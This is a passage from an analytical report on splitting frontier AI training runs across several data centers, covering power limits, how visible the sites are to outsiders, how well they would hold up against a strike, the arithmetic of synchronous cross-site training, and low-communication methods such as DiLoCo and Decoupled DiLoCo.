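Developers that have a choice seem to prefer large sites. Crusoe, which builds data centers for AI companies, says it designed a 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming to grow to 10 gigawatts, enough for Epoch AI's entire hypothetical training run.

### Why they spread out anyway

The main reason is electricity. John Ketchum, who heads the utility company NextEra, has said that some American sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Epoch AI found no underused gas plant with much more than 800 megawatts to spare. The country as a whole has far more spare capacity, but it is scattered. One study that Epoch AI cites found room on the grid for 76 gigawatts of new data centers, provided that they cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year,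 when demand peaks.

Utilities also hesitate to build power lines for a single huge customer that might go bankrupt or need less power than it expected. They can more easily resell several smaller contracts in different regions. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process. Some companies avoid the wait by running their own gas turbines, though in 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of such power. Very large loads can make a grid unstable, and even the strongest American transmission lines carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. A company that has filled one campus can also keep growing by linking another.

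Companies also cite limits on land and power as reasons to split training across sites. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that land and power made it attractive and "at this point necessary" to spread the work to a second Fairwater site, which GeekWire places roughly 700 miles from the first. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) adds that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a much smaller operator that joined two data centers 83 kilometers apart, and attributes the demand for such links to limits on power, land and permits.

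None of these reasons is protection against attack. Epoch AI comes closest, in a note saying that splitting a run over a thousand or more very small data centers would have little advantage "except perhaps for concealing them". Developers do care about ordinary breakdowns, and *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's new method for training across distant data centers partly as a way to cope with failing hardware.

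A company's reason for splitting training affects how it lays out its sites. A company that wanted protection would keep its sites similar in size, place them in different regions and make sure the run could continue without any one of them. One that only wants electricity has no reason to do any of this and will stop adding sites once it has enough power, so any protection it gains is a by-product.

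### What outsiders can see

In a 2025 Transformer article, *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lynette Bye concluded that split training mostly wouldn't let developers escape regulation. She drew on Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study government oversight of computing power. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a frontier model, even across several locations, and governments can follow their chip purchases. Each site would still be too big to keep secret, and connecting the sites with fiber would require large construction projects that are easy to track.

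Purchase records are much more useful to a developer's own government than to a foreign attacker. The visibility of the buildings and the fiber is what matters for strikes, and the evidence that the buildings are visible is much stronger than the evidence that the fiber is.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how private researchers find and measure data centers. Free satellite images show when builders clear land and add roofs. Sharper commercial images show the cooling equipment outside, and the number and size of its fans indicate how much power the chips inside can use. Epoch AI could check such an estimate against the true cooling capacity in two cases, and both times it was almost exactly right. Permits and construction progress also reveal schedules. When Epoch AI launched its database, it forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would start running in March 2026, and its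 later figures show the site operating by mid-April. Epoch AI has also estimated the capacity of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, according to its *AI data centers*.

Public tracking of data centers has gaps, though. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. It misses many sites below 100 megawatts. One of Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips, yet these buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI also often can't tell who uses a site, because rental agreements are secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that public lists of data centers vary in completeness and accuracy.

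If sites smaller than roughly 100 megawatts can escape notice, a developer would need at least two to hide a run of about 200 megawatts, the apparent size of GPT-6 Astra's. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects the next training run to use 400,000 GPUs. By the article's figures, the racks would draw about 780 megawatts, which would require eight such sites. A 10-gigawatt run would require a hundred. Hiding a run therefore gets harder as it grows, and splitting it among so many sites has drawbacks of its own.

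The argument about fiber is weaker. Microsoft built some of the fiber in its training network, but it also repurposed cables it had bought years earlier. WhiteFibre uses 12 strands of dark fiber, meaning cable that had been laid but was not in use. Even new construction may be hard to notice. By Epoch AI's figures, neighboring sites in its 10-gigawatt plan would need about 240 strands between them, which would fit in one standard 288-strand cable. A trench for one cable beside a highway looks much like any other. An attacker could therefore see the large sites and still not know which of them train together.

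Bye noted one exception to her conclusion, writing that the growth of reinforcement learning might make both the huge sites and the new fiber unnecessary. Bye edited both of the Epoch AI articles on decentralized training discussed here, and Heim commented on one of them, so their agreement counts for less than it would if they had reached it independently.

### Could volunteers train a frontier model?

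The view that dispersal helps only in part would be wrong if developers could train models without large sites, for example over the ordinary internet on thousands of computers owned by volunteers or small companies. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) concluded that such training is technically feasible at frontier scale, but that these networks are unlikely to gather that much computing power this decade.

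Slow connections are the main technical problem. A home connection typically uploads at about 60 megabits per second. If volunteers exchanged the full gradient at every step, a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, would take about 5,000 years to train. Low-communication methods and compression greatly reduce the traffic, with some loss of quality. Epoch AI reviewed over 100 papers and found enough of these techniques to be optimistic, though researchers have yet to test many of them at scale or in combination.

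The supply of chips is much less certain. The largest volunteer-style pretraining runs had used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest frontier models. Their computation had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that of frontier runs had recently grown about 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the volunteer-style runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI compared today's decentralized training networks with the largest networks built for other purposes. Folding@home at its peak could have trained a model of roughly GPT-4's scale in 100 days. The machines that run Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, which would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, enough for a frontier training run at the time. From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimated that today's decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. Because that range is so wide, the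 forecast depends largely on frontier companies continuing to build at their present pace.

A frontier developer has little reason to train its models on a volunteer network. It can afford more efficient data centers, and the usual low-communication methods give every participant a full copy of the model, which a company that guards its weights wouldn't share with strangers. Volunteer networks might therefore keep somewhat weaker models available whatever happened to the large campuses, but they wouldn't save a project whose data centers had been struck.

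### How the forecasts have held up

The prediction that companies would build large campuses has held up well. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and two sites now exceed a gigawatt. Google fits the prediction even though it already owned many medium-sized sites. By June 2026 it had 13 sites in Epoch AI's records, with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in total and about 310,000 at the largest. Yet Epoch AI expects a single new Google site, Goodnight, to reach 2 million by October 2027.

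GPT-6 Astra's training run, the largest with a known location, took 90 to 120 days at a single campus, according to a second-hand account in Infobae. Infobae adds that the 400,000-GPU run Huang expects could fill that entire complex. The next step up in scale might therefore still take place at a single site.

Epoch AI seems to have been less accurate about timing. It expected developers to reach multi-gigawatt campuses before splitting their runs, but Microsoft began linking its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta in 2025. Atlanta, the larger site, still had only 636 megawatts of computing power in late 2026. The link was of limited use at first because the Wisconsin site had no AI chips running when Microsoft announced the link. ServerNews' *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине* later reported that Wisconsin had opened ahead of schedule and that the two sites now formed one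 distributed system. Microsoft's announcements describe training one model across several sites but don't name any model it trained this way.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, Cisco and Marvell are developing routers, chips and optical links to connect distant clusters, while Google's new Virgo network is meant to make a whole campus work as one system. Because Virgo joins buildings that are close together, it helps with power and space but offers much less protection against a missile attack.

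On present evidence, a dispersed frontier run is more likely to use two or three giant sites than ten or twenty. Even two would help. Suppose a 100-day run is divided equally between two sites, with the same simplifying assumptions as in the ten-site example. Destroying one site at the start delays the run by 100 days, and destroying one on day 60 delays it by 40. To cause a six-month delay, an attacker would have to destroy both. With 23 equal sites, the same delay would require destroying 15 at the start or 19 on day 60. Two large, remote sites are much easier to attack than 15, and an attack on them might still look limited, so this much dispersal makes a strike less attractive but doesn't rule it out.

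### The questions that divide the three views

All three views accept that today's largest runs are concentrated and that developers are learning to spread them out. They differ over how far this can go and how much it would help, which comes down to six questions:

1. **Can developers split a frontier run?** If large pretraining runs work well only on one campus, an attacker can still stop the run there, however many other sites the company owns.
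2. **How much progress does a strike erase?** That depends on how recent a checkpoint survives elsewhere.
3. **Can the remaining sites go on?** Without software that tolerates the loss of a site, adding sites only gives an attacker more places from which to halt the run.
4. **How long does rebuilding take?** A developer that can replace its chips in weeks has little need of dispersal, but one that must wait two years depends on whatever capacity survives.
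5. **How much speed does the developer give up?** It pays this price on every dispersed run, whether or not anyone attacks.
6. **Are there more sites than an attacker can strike?** The answer depends on how evenly the developer divides the run, and on how large an attack the rival is prepared to launch.

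## Training one model across several data centers at full speed

Google has trained several of its Gemini models in more than one data center at a time, using the same synchronous training that developers use on a single campus. This method doesn't reduce the quality of the model, but it can take longer because chips may have to wait while gradients travel between sites. Simple arithmetic gives a good estimate of the wait, which depends far more on the capacity of the fiber than on the distance.

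### How the sites stay in step

Synchronous training between sites relies on data parallelism, with a full copy of the model at each site. Each site processes a share of every batch in proportion to its computing capacity. The sites then average their gradients, giving more weight to sites that processed more text, and each site applies the same averaged gradient to its copy of the model.

The gradient of a whole batch is the average of the gradients of its parts, so the result doesn't depend on where each part is computed. Apart from tiny rounding errors, the sites update the weights just as one large campus would. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo give up this equivalence to send less data.

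Exchanging the gradients is the difficult part, and engineers arrange it so that as little data as possible crosses the long link. In a three-stage method described by Nvidia, the chips inside each data center first add up their gradients, so that each chip holds the site's total for one slice of the gradient. Each chip then combines its slice with the matching slice from the other site. Finally, the chips inside each site share the finished slices so that every chip has the whole result. The long link carries only one total per site, however many thousands of chips contributed to it. Nvidia has since added support for links between data centers to its standard communication library, so developers can split work this way with few changes to their software.

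Engineers can connect three or more sites in a ring. Each site cuts its gradient into as many pieces as there are sites. Each piece travels around the ring, and every site adds its own numbers to it until the piece holds the total for all of them. The totals then travel around the ring until every site has the full set. If pieces move in both directions at once, no link has to carry more than one whole gradient each way, however many sites there are. Spreading a run across more sites therefore requires more links, but not faster ones.

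Sites can also divide a run through pipeline parallelism, in which each site holds different layers of the model. Nvidia considers this method suitable for long links too, because the sites exchange results only where one group of layers ends and the next begins. *GeoPipe* (2025) describes a pipeline-parallel system with a small testbed of 64 Ascend chips in three data centers and links totaling 3.2 terabits per second over 120 kilometers. But no site has a complete model, so after a strike on one, the others could not continue training until engineers restored the missing layers from a checkpoint. Data parallelism is much better for a developer worried about strikes because it keeps a full copy of the model at every site.

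### How long one exchange takes

The time for one exchange has two parts, the time to put the data onto the fiber and the time the signal takes to arrive:

exchange time = (number of weights × bits per weight) ÷ link bandwidth + fiber length × 5 microseconds per kilometer

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which in 2025 was the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew, has 2 trillion weights. At 16 bits per weight, the gradient of a model that size is 32 terabits. A link with the capacity of the MAREA cable, 200 terabits per second, can send it in 0.16 seconds. If the sites are 1,000 kilometers apart, the signal takes another 0.005 seconds to travel between them.

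The table gives the sending time alone for that model and for the much larger one in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example.

| Link bandwidth | 2 trillion weights | 72 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second (ordinary business internet) | 53 minutes | 32 hours |
| 200 terabits per second (MAREA) | 0.16 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
| 1 petabit per second (1,000 terabits) | 0.03 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
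| 6 petabits per second | 0.005 seconds | 0.19 seconds |

Distance between sites matters little compared with bandwidth. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that another data center can be 50 milliseconds away without much effect, because a training step for a large model usually takes at least a few seconds. His colleague Noam Shazeer added that bandwidth is what counts, and that "you're pretty good" if the sites can combine their gradients and update every copy of the model within the time of one step.

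The formula overstates the delay to the run because it assumes that the chips sit idle during the exchange. Much of the exchange can overlap with the calculation. The chips finish the gradient for the model's last layers first and can start sending it while they work on the earlier ones. Nvidia also cuts the traffic into chunks and sends them while the chips are computing.

### Epoch AI's example in full

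Epoch AI's plan for a 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites is the most complete public calculation of this kind. It assumes about 51,000 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs. In 100 days, they could do about 100 times as much computation as was used to train Grok 4, which was the largest training run when Epoch AI published the plan. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion weights and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Only about 4 trillion weights would be active for any one token, but the sites must still exchange gradients for all 72 trillion.

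Epoch AI allowed each exchange to take up to 5 percent as long as the calculation. With a step of about 5 seconds, that is a quarter of a second. The calculation then runs as follows:

- The gradient is 72 trillion × 16 bits, or about 1.15 petabits.
- At 6 petabits per second, sending it takes 0.19 seconds.
- The signal needs 0.024 seconds to travel the ring's 4,800 kilometers.
- One exchange therefore takes about 0.22 seconds.

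The equipment at each site adds about 28 microseconds, or less than a millisecond for all 23 sites together. Epoch AI also expects transmission errors to force about one small resend per exchange, which adds another millisecond. The exchanges take about four and a half days in total over the run's 1.8 million steps, assuming none of that time overlaps with the calculation.

Connecting the sites at six petabits per second is not very expensive, although that is 30 times MAREA's capacity. One pair of fibers can carry 51.2 terabits per second, so each link needs about 120 pairs. Burying the cable costs around $53,000 per kilometer and the fiber around $6,700 per kilometer, for a total of $290 million around the ring. Each site also needs about 240 optical switches at roughly $20,000 each, which adds $120 million across all the sites. The whole network costs $410 million, compared with about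 $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks.

Exchanging the same gradient once over an ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second business connection would take 32 hours, and 1.8 million exchanges would take more than 6,500 years.

The batch size is the assumption most open to doubt. Epoch AI arrived at 1.1 billion tokens, about 17 times the largest batch DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, by extrapolating from research by Bergsma and colleagues, who found that the largest useful batch grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. If the largest useful batch were a quarter of Epoch AI's figure, the run would need four times as many steps, and each would last only 1.2 seconds. The same exchange would then take 18 percent as long as the calculation and could add 18 days to the run. The developer could shorten the exchange by buying more bandwidth, but the signal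 would still take 0.024 seconds to travel. That delay is only 2 percent of the shorter step, so a smaller batch would make the network more expensive without ruling out the plan.

Some researchers are less optimistic about synchronous training between cities. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) calls it infeasible over a wide area network, whose links are long, unequal and low in capacity. It proposes putting reprogrammable chips in the network to copy and add up the sites' updates in transit. *GeoPipe* also describes slow links that delay the whole run, and data lost on routes of tens to hundreds of kilometers.

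The disagreement seems to come mostly from different assumptions about the developer's network. *GeoPipe* describes sites as usually sharing existing regional connections with other traffic, while Epoch AI assumes fiber used only for training. Kryś and colleagues cite analysis suggesting that the largest cloud companies could get enough capacity from unused fiber already in the ground across the United States. Full-speed training between distant cities is therefore possible mainly for companies that can buy, lease or build dedicated fiber. These probably include every frontier American developer or its cloud provider, but not startups that train models over the ordinary internet.

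### What developers have trained this way

Google has disclosed the most about this kind of training. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google trained Gemini Ultra on a large fleet of its TPUv4 chips across several data centers. The chips were grouped into superpods of 4,096. Chips within a superpod shared the work on one copy of the model, while different superpods processed different data. Google's network between data centers was fast enough to keep all the superpods synchronous. According to Lockwood's *multicluster training*, a collection of public statements on the subject, Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, said the run used several sites and several clusters within each site.

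None of this shows how far apart the data centers were, but Dean told Patel that Google had trained Gemini 1.5 with chips in several metropolitan areas. He said the connection between them had a fairly long delay but high bandwidth, and that this "works fine". He also said Google's largest runs were fully synchronous across metropolitan areas. His figure of 50 milliseconds looks like an illustration, since a signal could travel 5,000 kilometers of fiber and back in that time.

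Dean and Shazeer also explained why Google prefers to keep its sites synchronous. In its early years of AI research, Google let copies of a model send in their updates whenever they were ready. That made it easy to add machines, but the results depended on which machines were slow that day, so researchers couldn't repeat an experiment exactly. Dean still expects some pressure to relax synchronization as runs grow.

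Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports synchronous training on several groups of 8,960 TPUv5p chips, again in multiple data centers. Epoch AI suspects that these were close together. It guessed from the model's release date how much computation the training had taken, and estimated that the run used between 2 and 20 of these groups, which would fit in two to four buildings, perhaps on one campus. This is a guess based on other guesses, but the phrase "multiple datacenters" doesn't rule out neighboring buildings, and a run spread over those may not be much harder to attack than a run in a single building.

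Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters because the computing power "was not available as part of one cluster". He gave no distances, so the clusters may or may not have been in different cities. A paper on power supply that Lockwood attributes to OpenAI mentions training jobs that occupy multiple data centers on the same grid, which could be next to each other or several states apart. OpenAI later trained the larger GPT-6 Astra at its single campus in Texas, which fits the view that developers split runs only when they must.

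Nvidia has published the best-documented test over a known distance, which Epoch AI dates to May 2025. Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion weights, on 3,072 GPUs in a Chicago data center. It then repeated the training with half the GPUs in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. The divided run reached over 96 percent of the single-site speed, so a 100-day run would take about 104 days. Signals took 21 milliseconds to travel between the sites and back, about twice what the formula gives for 2,000 kilometers of fiber. The cable probably took an indirect route, or the equipment along it added delay, so the straight-line distance between sites gives only a minimum for the delay.

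The test has some limits as evidence about frontier training. It used about one-thirtieth as many GPUs as GPT-6 Astra's training, and Nvidia, which sells the hardware, reported the speed but not how long the divided run lasted or how good the resulting model was. Still, the result matches the arithmetic, and nothing in the method suggests that the slowdown would grow sharply with more chips if the link's capacity grew with them.

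### What companies say they can do

Microsoft has described the most ambitious network, which links its Fairwater site in Wisconsin to its Atlanta site, which started running in October 2025. Microsoft plans to train models synchronously across the two. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, said that nobody had really run into the problem of training across regions before, because nobody had reached Microsoft's scale. This seems to conflict with Dean's account of Gemini 1.5, unless Russinovich meant only runs of the size Microsoft was planning.

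According to Lockwood, Scott Guthrie, who heads Microsoft's cloud and AI business, said in 2025 that the company's long-distance network could carry up to 400 terabits per second. At that speed, two sites could exchange the gradient of a 2-trillion-weight model in less than a tenth of a second. Microsoft also says that the network of Fairwater sites can support models with hundreds of trillions of weights. The gradient of a 100-trillion-weight model would take about 4 seconds to send, nearly as long as an entire step in Epoch AI's example. Microsoft would then need a faster connection, some way to compress the gradient, or enough overlap between communication and computation to hide the delay. It may well have expanded the network since, and Guthrie's figure may not describe the capacity between any particular pair of sites.

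Guthrie also told Patel in November 2025 that a nearby Fairwater site, then under construction, would join a one-petabit network, while a separate long-distance network would connect to the sites near Milwaukee. If these figures are comparable, neighboring sites get at least two and a half times as much bandwidth as distant ones. Developers would therefore have reason to put the parts of a run that need the most bandwidth in neighboring sites, which would be easier to attack together.

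Microsoft finished building its first data center at the Wisconsin site in June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Patel that Microsoft aims to combine sites for a large training job but will also use them to generate data and serve users.

On a larger scale, Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) say in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* that Google can connect 134,000 of its newest training chips in one data center and more than a million across several sites in a single training cluster. They name no model trained at that size and give no distances between sites. Nvidia's Spectrum-XGS networking equipment has the same purpose, and the company presents it as a way to link data centers across cities, nations and continents (insideHPC, *The AI Superfactory*, 2025).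 These announcements show where companies expect demand, but they are much weaker evidence than a completed training run.

### Nearby buildings and distant cities

The public evidence looks thinner when sorted by distance, which is what matters most for a physical attack.

| Project | What the company has disclosed | Distance between sites |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (2023) | A finished frontier model | Undisclosed |
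| Gemini 1.5 (2024) | A finished frontier model | Several metropolitan areas |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | A finished frontier model, trained on several clusters | Undisclosed |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | A finished frontier model | Undisclosed; possibly neighboring buildings |
| Nemotron-4 340B test (2025) | Training speed on 3,072 GPUs | About 1,000 km |
| Microsoft Fairwater (2025–2026) | A working network, with no named model | About 1,100 km |
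| Google's newest TPUs (2026) | A capability of over a million chips | Undisclosed |

Gemini 1.5 is the strongest case, because it was a frontier model and a senior Google engineer has said that its training sites were in different metropolitan areas. But it dates from 2024, and Google hasn't said how it divided the chips among them. If 90 percent were in one city, an attacker could have stopped most of the run with one strike. Nvidia's test and Microsoft's network cover the distances that a dispersed run would need, but neither is publicly known to have produced a finished frontier model.

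The permits, engineering work and extra points of failure mentioned earlier are more likely obstacles than the cost of the fiber. If a developer trained a model with 2 trillion weights at two sites as far apart as Microsoft's, with steps of 5 seconds and 5 percent of that time allowed for the exchange, it would need about 130 terabits per second. At Epoch AI's prices and capacities, three pairs of fiber would carry that, and burying a new cable the whole way would cost around $60 million. That is less than 0.2 percent of the capital cost Epoch AI estimates for the Colossus 2 data center.

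## Training with little communication: DiLoCo and its successors

Full-speed training between distant cities needs dedicated fiber because the sites exchange a whole gradient at every step. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites merge their copies. The best-known method, DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), was developed by Google researchers and can cut traffic between sites several hundredfold. A developer using it could link more places over cheaper connections and would depend less on any one cable. But the merged model differs from the one a single campus would have produced, so only experiments can show whether it is as good. Results so far are encouraging but come from models far smaller than frontier models.

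### How DiLoCo merges separate copies

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted the method from federated learning, a way to train one model on many phones without collecting the data on them. Each group of chips, called a learner, holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own share of the text. One round goes as follows:

1. All *M* learners start from the same weights, θ.
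2. Each learner trains by itself for *H* steps with an ordinary optimizer. Learner *m* ends up with weights θₘ.
3. Each learner computes the difference Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The learners average their differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ *M*.
5. A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. Every learner copies the new θ, and the next round begins.

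Only the averaging requires traffic between sites. It moves about as much data as one ordinary gradient exchange but happens only once every *H* steps.

If the outer optimizer simply subtracted Δ from θ, the result would be the plain average of the learners' weights. Douillard, Feng and colleagues found that this worked poorly. They got the best results with a form of momentum, in which each update continues partly in the direction of earlier ones:

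v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

Here v is a running total of past differences, μ sets how much of it carries over to the next round, and η sets the size of the update. They used μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, point out that Δ is generally not the gradient of any function, so the evidence for the method is mostly experimental.

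DiLoCo's main experiment in 2023 trained a model with 150 million weights using eight learners that merged every 500 steps. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better, was 15.02 for DiLoCo and 15.30 for synchronous training with the same data and computing power. A third run processed the same text in eight times as many successive steps and reached 14.72, but took eight times as long. Steps that learners take separately therefore improve the model slightly less than the same number of steps taken one after another.

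When the researchers merged every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, the model became only slightly worse, with perplexity rising by 2.9 percent. But their largest model had 400 million weights, about a thousandth as many as the leading models of the time, and using more than eight learners brought little improvement. The researchers also assumed that all learners ran at the same speed.

### Sending the model in pieces

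DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but still sends the whole model in one burst while the learners wait. The developer has to pay for a fast connection that is idle most of the time or accept long pauses. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) spreads the traffic out by splitting the model into fragments of three layers and merging them at different times. Each fragment still merges once every *H* steps. In a model with 24 layers, this lowers the peak traffic eightfold.

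The learners also keep training while a fragment is in transit, then combine the merged version with their own. Delays of up to ten steps raised the loss, the prediction error that training tries to reduce, by less than 0.2 percent. To save more bandwidth, the researchers rounded each number to 4 bits before sending it.

They tested all of this on a model with a billion weights and up to 250 billion tokens of text, merging each fragment every 100 steps. The final loss was 2.45, the same as with synchronous training, but the learners exchanged 11 terabytes of data instead of 4,418. They calculated that with a connection of one gigabit per second, the synchronous run would take 1,097 hours and theirs 8.75.

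Their best-known figures for larger models come from a simulation. For chips training a model with 100 billion weights to spend 95 percent of their time computing, they would need a connection of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, compared with about 300 for synchronous training. The largest model the researchers actually trained had 4 billion weights.

### The effect of model size and the number of learners

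Charles and colleagues tested whether DiLoCo still produces good models at larger sizes. They trained models of seven sizes both synchronously and with DiLoCo, which merged every 30 steps, and tuned the settings for each. The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was than synchronous training's for three of those sizes.

| Number of weights | 2 learners | 4 learners | 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
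| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty shrinks as the model grows and rises with the number of learners. The researchers predicted from this trend that DiLoCo with two learners would beat synchronous training above several billion weights. They then trained models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights, and DiLoCo did beat synchronous training, using less than a hundredth of the communication.

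Part of that advantage probably doesn't come from splitting the run. DiLoCo with a single learner, which involves no communication between learners, also beat synchronous training at every size, by 0.1 to 0.4 percent. The outer optimizer seems useful on its own, and a developer could use it on a single campus.

The percentages also understate the penalty, because loss falls slowly as computation increases. In the synchronous runs, going from 1.3 billion to 2.4 billion weights took about 3.4 times as much computation and lowered the loss by about 5.4 percent. At that rate, making up the 1.1 percent penalty for eight learners would take about a quarter more computation. Epoch AI similarly estimated from the same experiments that going from one learner to eight is like losing a third of the training computation. If the pattern continued, 10,000 learners would need six times as much computation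 as a centralized run.

This matters much more for volunteers than for a large company. A frontier developer could treat each campus as one learner, however many chips it had, and would probably have only two or three learners.

### Learners that don't wait for each other

The original DiLoCo and the streaming version both need every learner to take part in each merge. If a strike destroyed one site, the others would stop at the next merge, just as they would in synchronous training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this weakness by putting a coordinating program, the syncer, between the learners. Each learner normally communicates only with the syncer and never waits for the others.

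They divided the model into 24 fragments of similar size. One fragment comes due at every step, so each is merged once every 24 steps. After every step, each learner reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment. When a fragment comes due, the syncer collects it from the learners that have reported, merges the copies, applies the outer optimizer and sends out the result. The learners keep training in the meantime and replace their copies of the fragment when the new one arrives. The exchange is allotted two steps.

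#### Quorum and grace window

The syncer can proceed once a minimum number of learners, the quorum, has reported. In most of the tests the quorum was one, so a single working learner could keep the run moving. But a merge that includes only one learner makes no use of what the others have learned. The syncer therefore waits a little longer for latecomers, a delay the researchers call the grace window. It has to fit within the slack in the schedule:

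slack = (steps allowed for the exchange × time per step) − (time to reach the quorum + time to merge)

Suppose a step takes 5 seconds and the exchange may overlap two steps, or 10 seconds. If gathering the quorum takes 1 second and the merge takes 4, there are 5 seconds of slack. The syncer may use a set fraction of that slack without delaying training.

The researchers tested the rule on a 2-billion-weight model with eight learners that used two kinds of TPU and ran at different speeds.

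| Rule for the syncer | Time spent on useful training | Average on text tests | Average on image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Start with one, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Start with one, with a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

With the grace window, the model was about as good as when the syncer waited for all participants, but it was much worse without the window, even though the chips stayed busy.

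#### Weighting the learners

The syncer also decides how much each learner counts in a merge:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

The first part gives a learner more weight the more text it has processed. The second gives more weight to larger batches, which produce more reliable updates. A learner that runs at half speed with full batches gets half the normal weight. A learner that has lost half its chips and processes half-size batches at the normal pace gets a quarter.

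Merging eight or more learners creates another difficulty. The researchers found that the learners' changes to the weights point in almost unrelated directions, so the average of eight changes is about a third as long as any one of them (1 ÷ √8). They corrected this by averaging length and direction separately for most of the model, which raised the average score on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5 with 16 learners.

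The syncer could become a shared dependency. It runs on ordinary processors and has one part for each learner, and the design assumes that this part keeps working when its learner fails. That assumption is reasonable when a chip breaks, but a developer preparing for a strike would have to keep the syncer, or a copy of it, somewhere that would survive the loss of a site.

### What Google measured and what it simulated

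In Google DeepMind's April 2026 announcement, Douillard reported that training across eight data centers needs connections of 198 gigabits per second with synchronous training and 0.84 with Decoupled DiLoCo. Both figures come from a simulation of a model with 5 billion weights, with one-second steps and chips that compute 95 percent of the time. The comparison applies 4-bit compression only to Decoupled DiLoCo. At 16 bits per weight, Decoupled DiLoCo would need 3.3 gigabits per second, which is 60 times less than synchronous training instead of 236 times less. The announcement's chart of goodput, the share of computing time that does useful training work, is also simulated.

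The test scores come from models that Google actually trained, although the researchers simulated hardware failures in some runs. Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1 percent and synchronous training 64.4 percent. These averages seem to be for a model with 5 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens, because that model averages 64.4 percent on 14 text and image tests with synchronous training. The gap is no larger than the normal variation between runs. At different rates of simulated failure, the averages ranged from 64.3 to 64.5 percent for synchronous training and from 64.2 to 64.7 percent for DiLoCo.

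Other results are mixed. In models with 2, 5 and 9 billion weights, DiLoCo and synchronous training did about equally well on text, but DiLoCo did worse on images at every size, by 2.1 points at 5 billion. It did better on images when the researchers trained the 2-billion-weight model on 50 times as much text. After a short round of further training, DiLoCo's 5-billion-weight model did worse than the synchronous one on a hard test of knowledge (18.6 against 21.4) and much better on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8). Differences that large in both directions are hard to interpret. The researchers also acknowledge that Acker and colleagues, who built their own version of DiLoCo in 2025, found it worse than synchronous training.

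Google also trained a model with 12 billion weights using eight learners in four regions of the United States: three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. The connections between them carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which Douillard says is within reach of existing internet links between data centers. The run was about as fast as one with all the learners in the same data center, because each merge took less time than a training step.

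Douillard also reported that the run was more than 20 times faster than synchronous training. That comparison is of little use for judging frontier projects, since both methods used the same slow connections. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call it "somewhat contrived", because a developer planning a large synchronous run would arrange enough bandwidth beforehand. Nvidia did so between Chicago and Virginia and lost less than 4 percent of its speed. The 12-billion-weight run is good evidence that DiLoCo works over weak connections, but test scores have been published only for models of up to 9 billion weights.

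### Merging without a central program

Another approach, *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), removes both the syncer and the exact merge and lets the learners' copies differ slightly. The researchers work at Pluralis Research, a company that develops training over the internet. In gossip methods, each learner averages its weights with one or a few others, and information reaches the whole group over several rounds.

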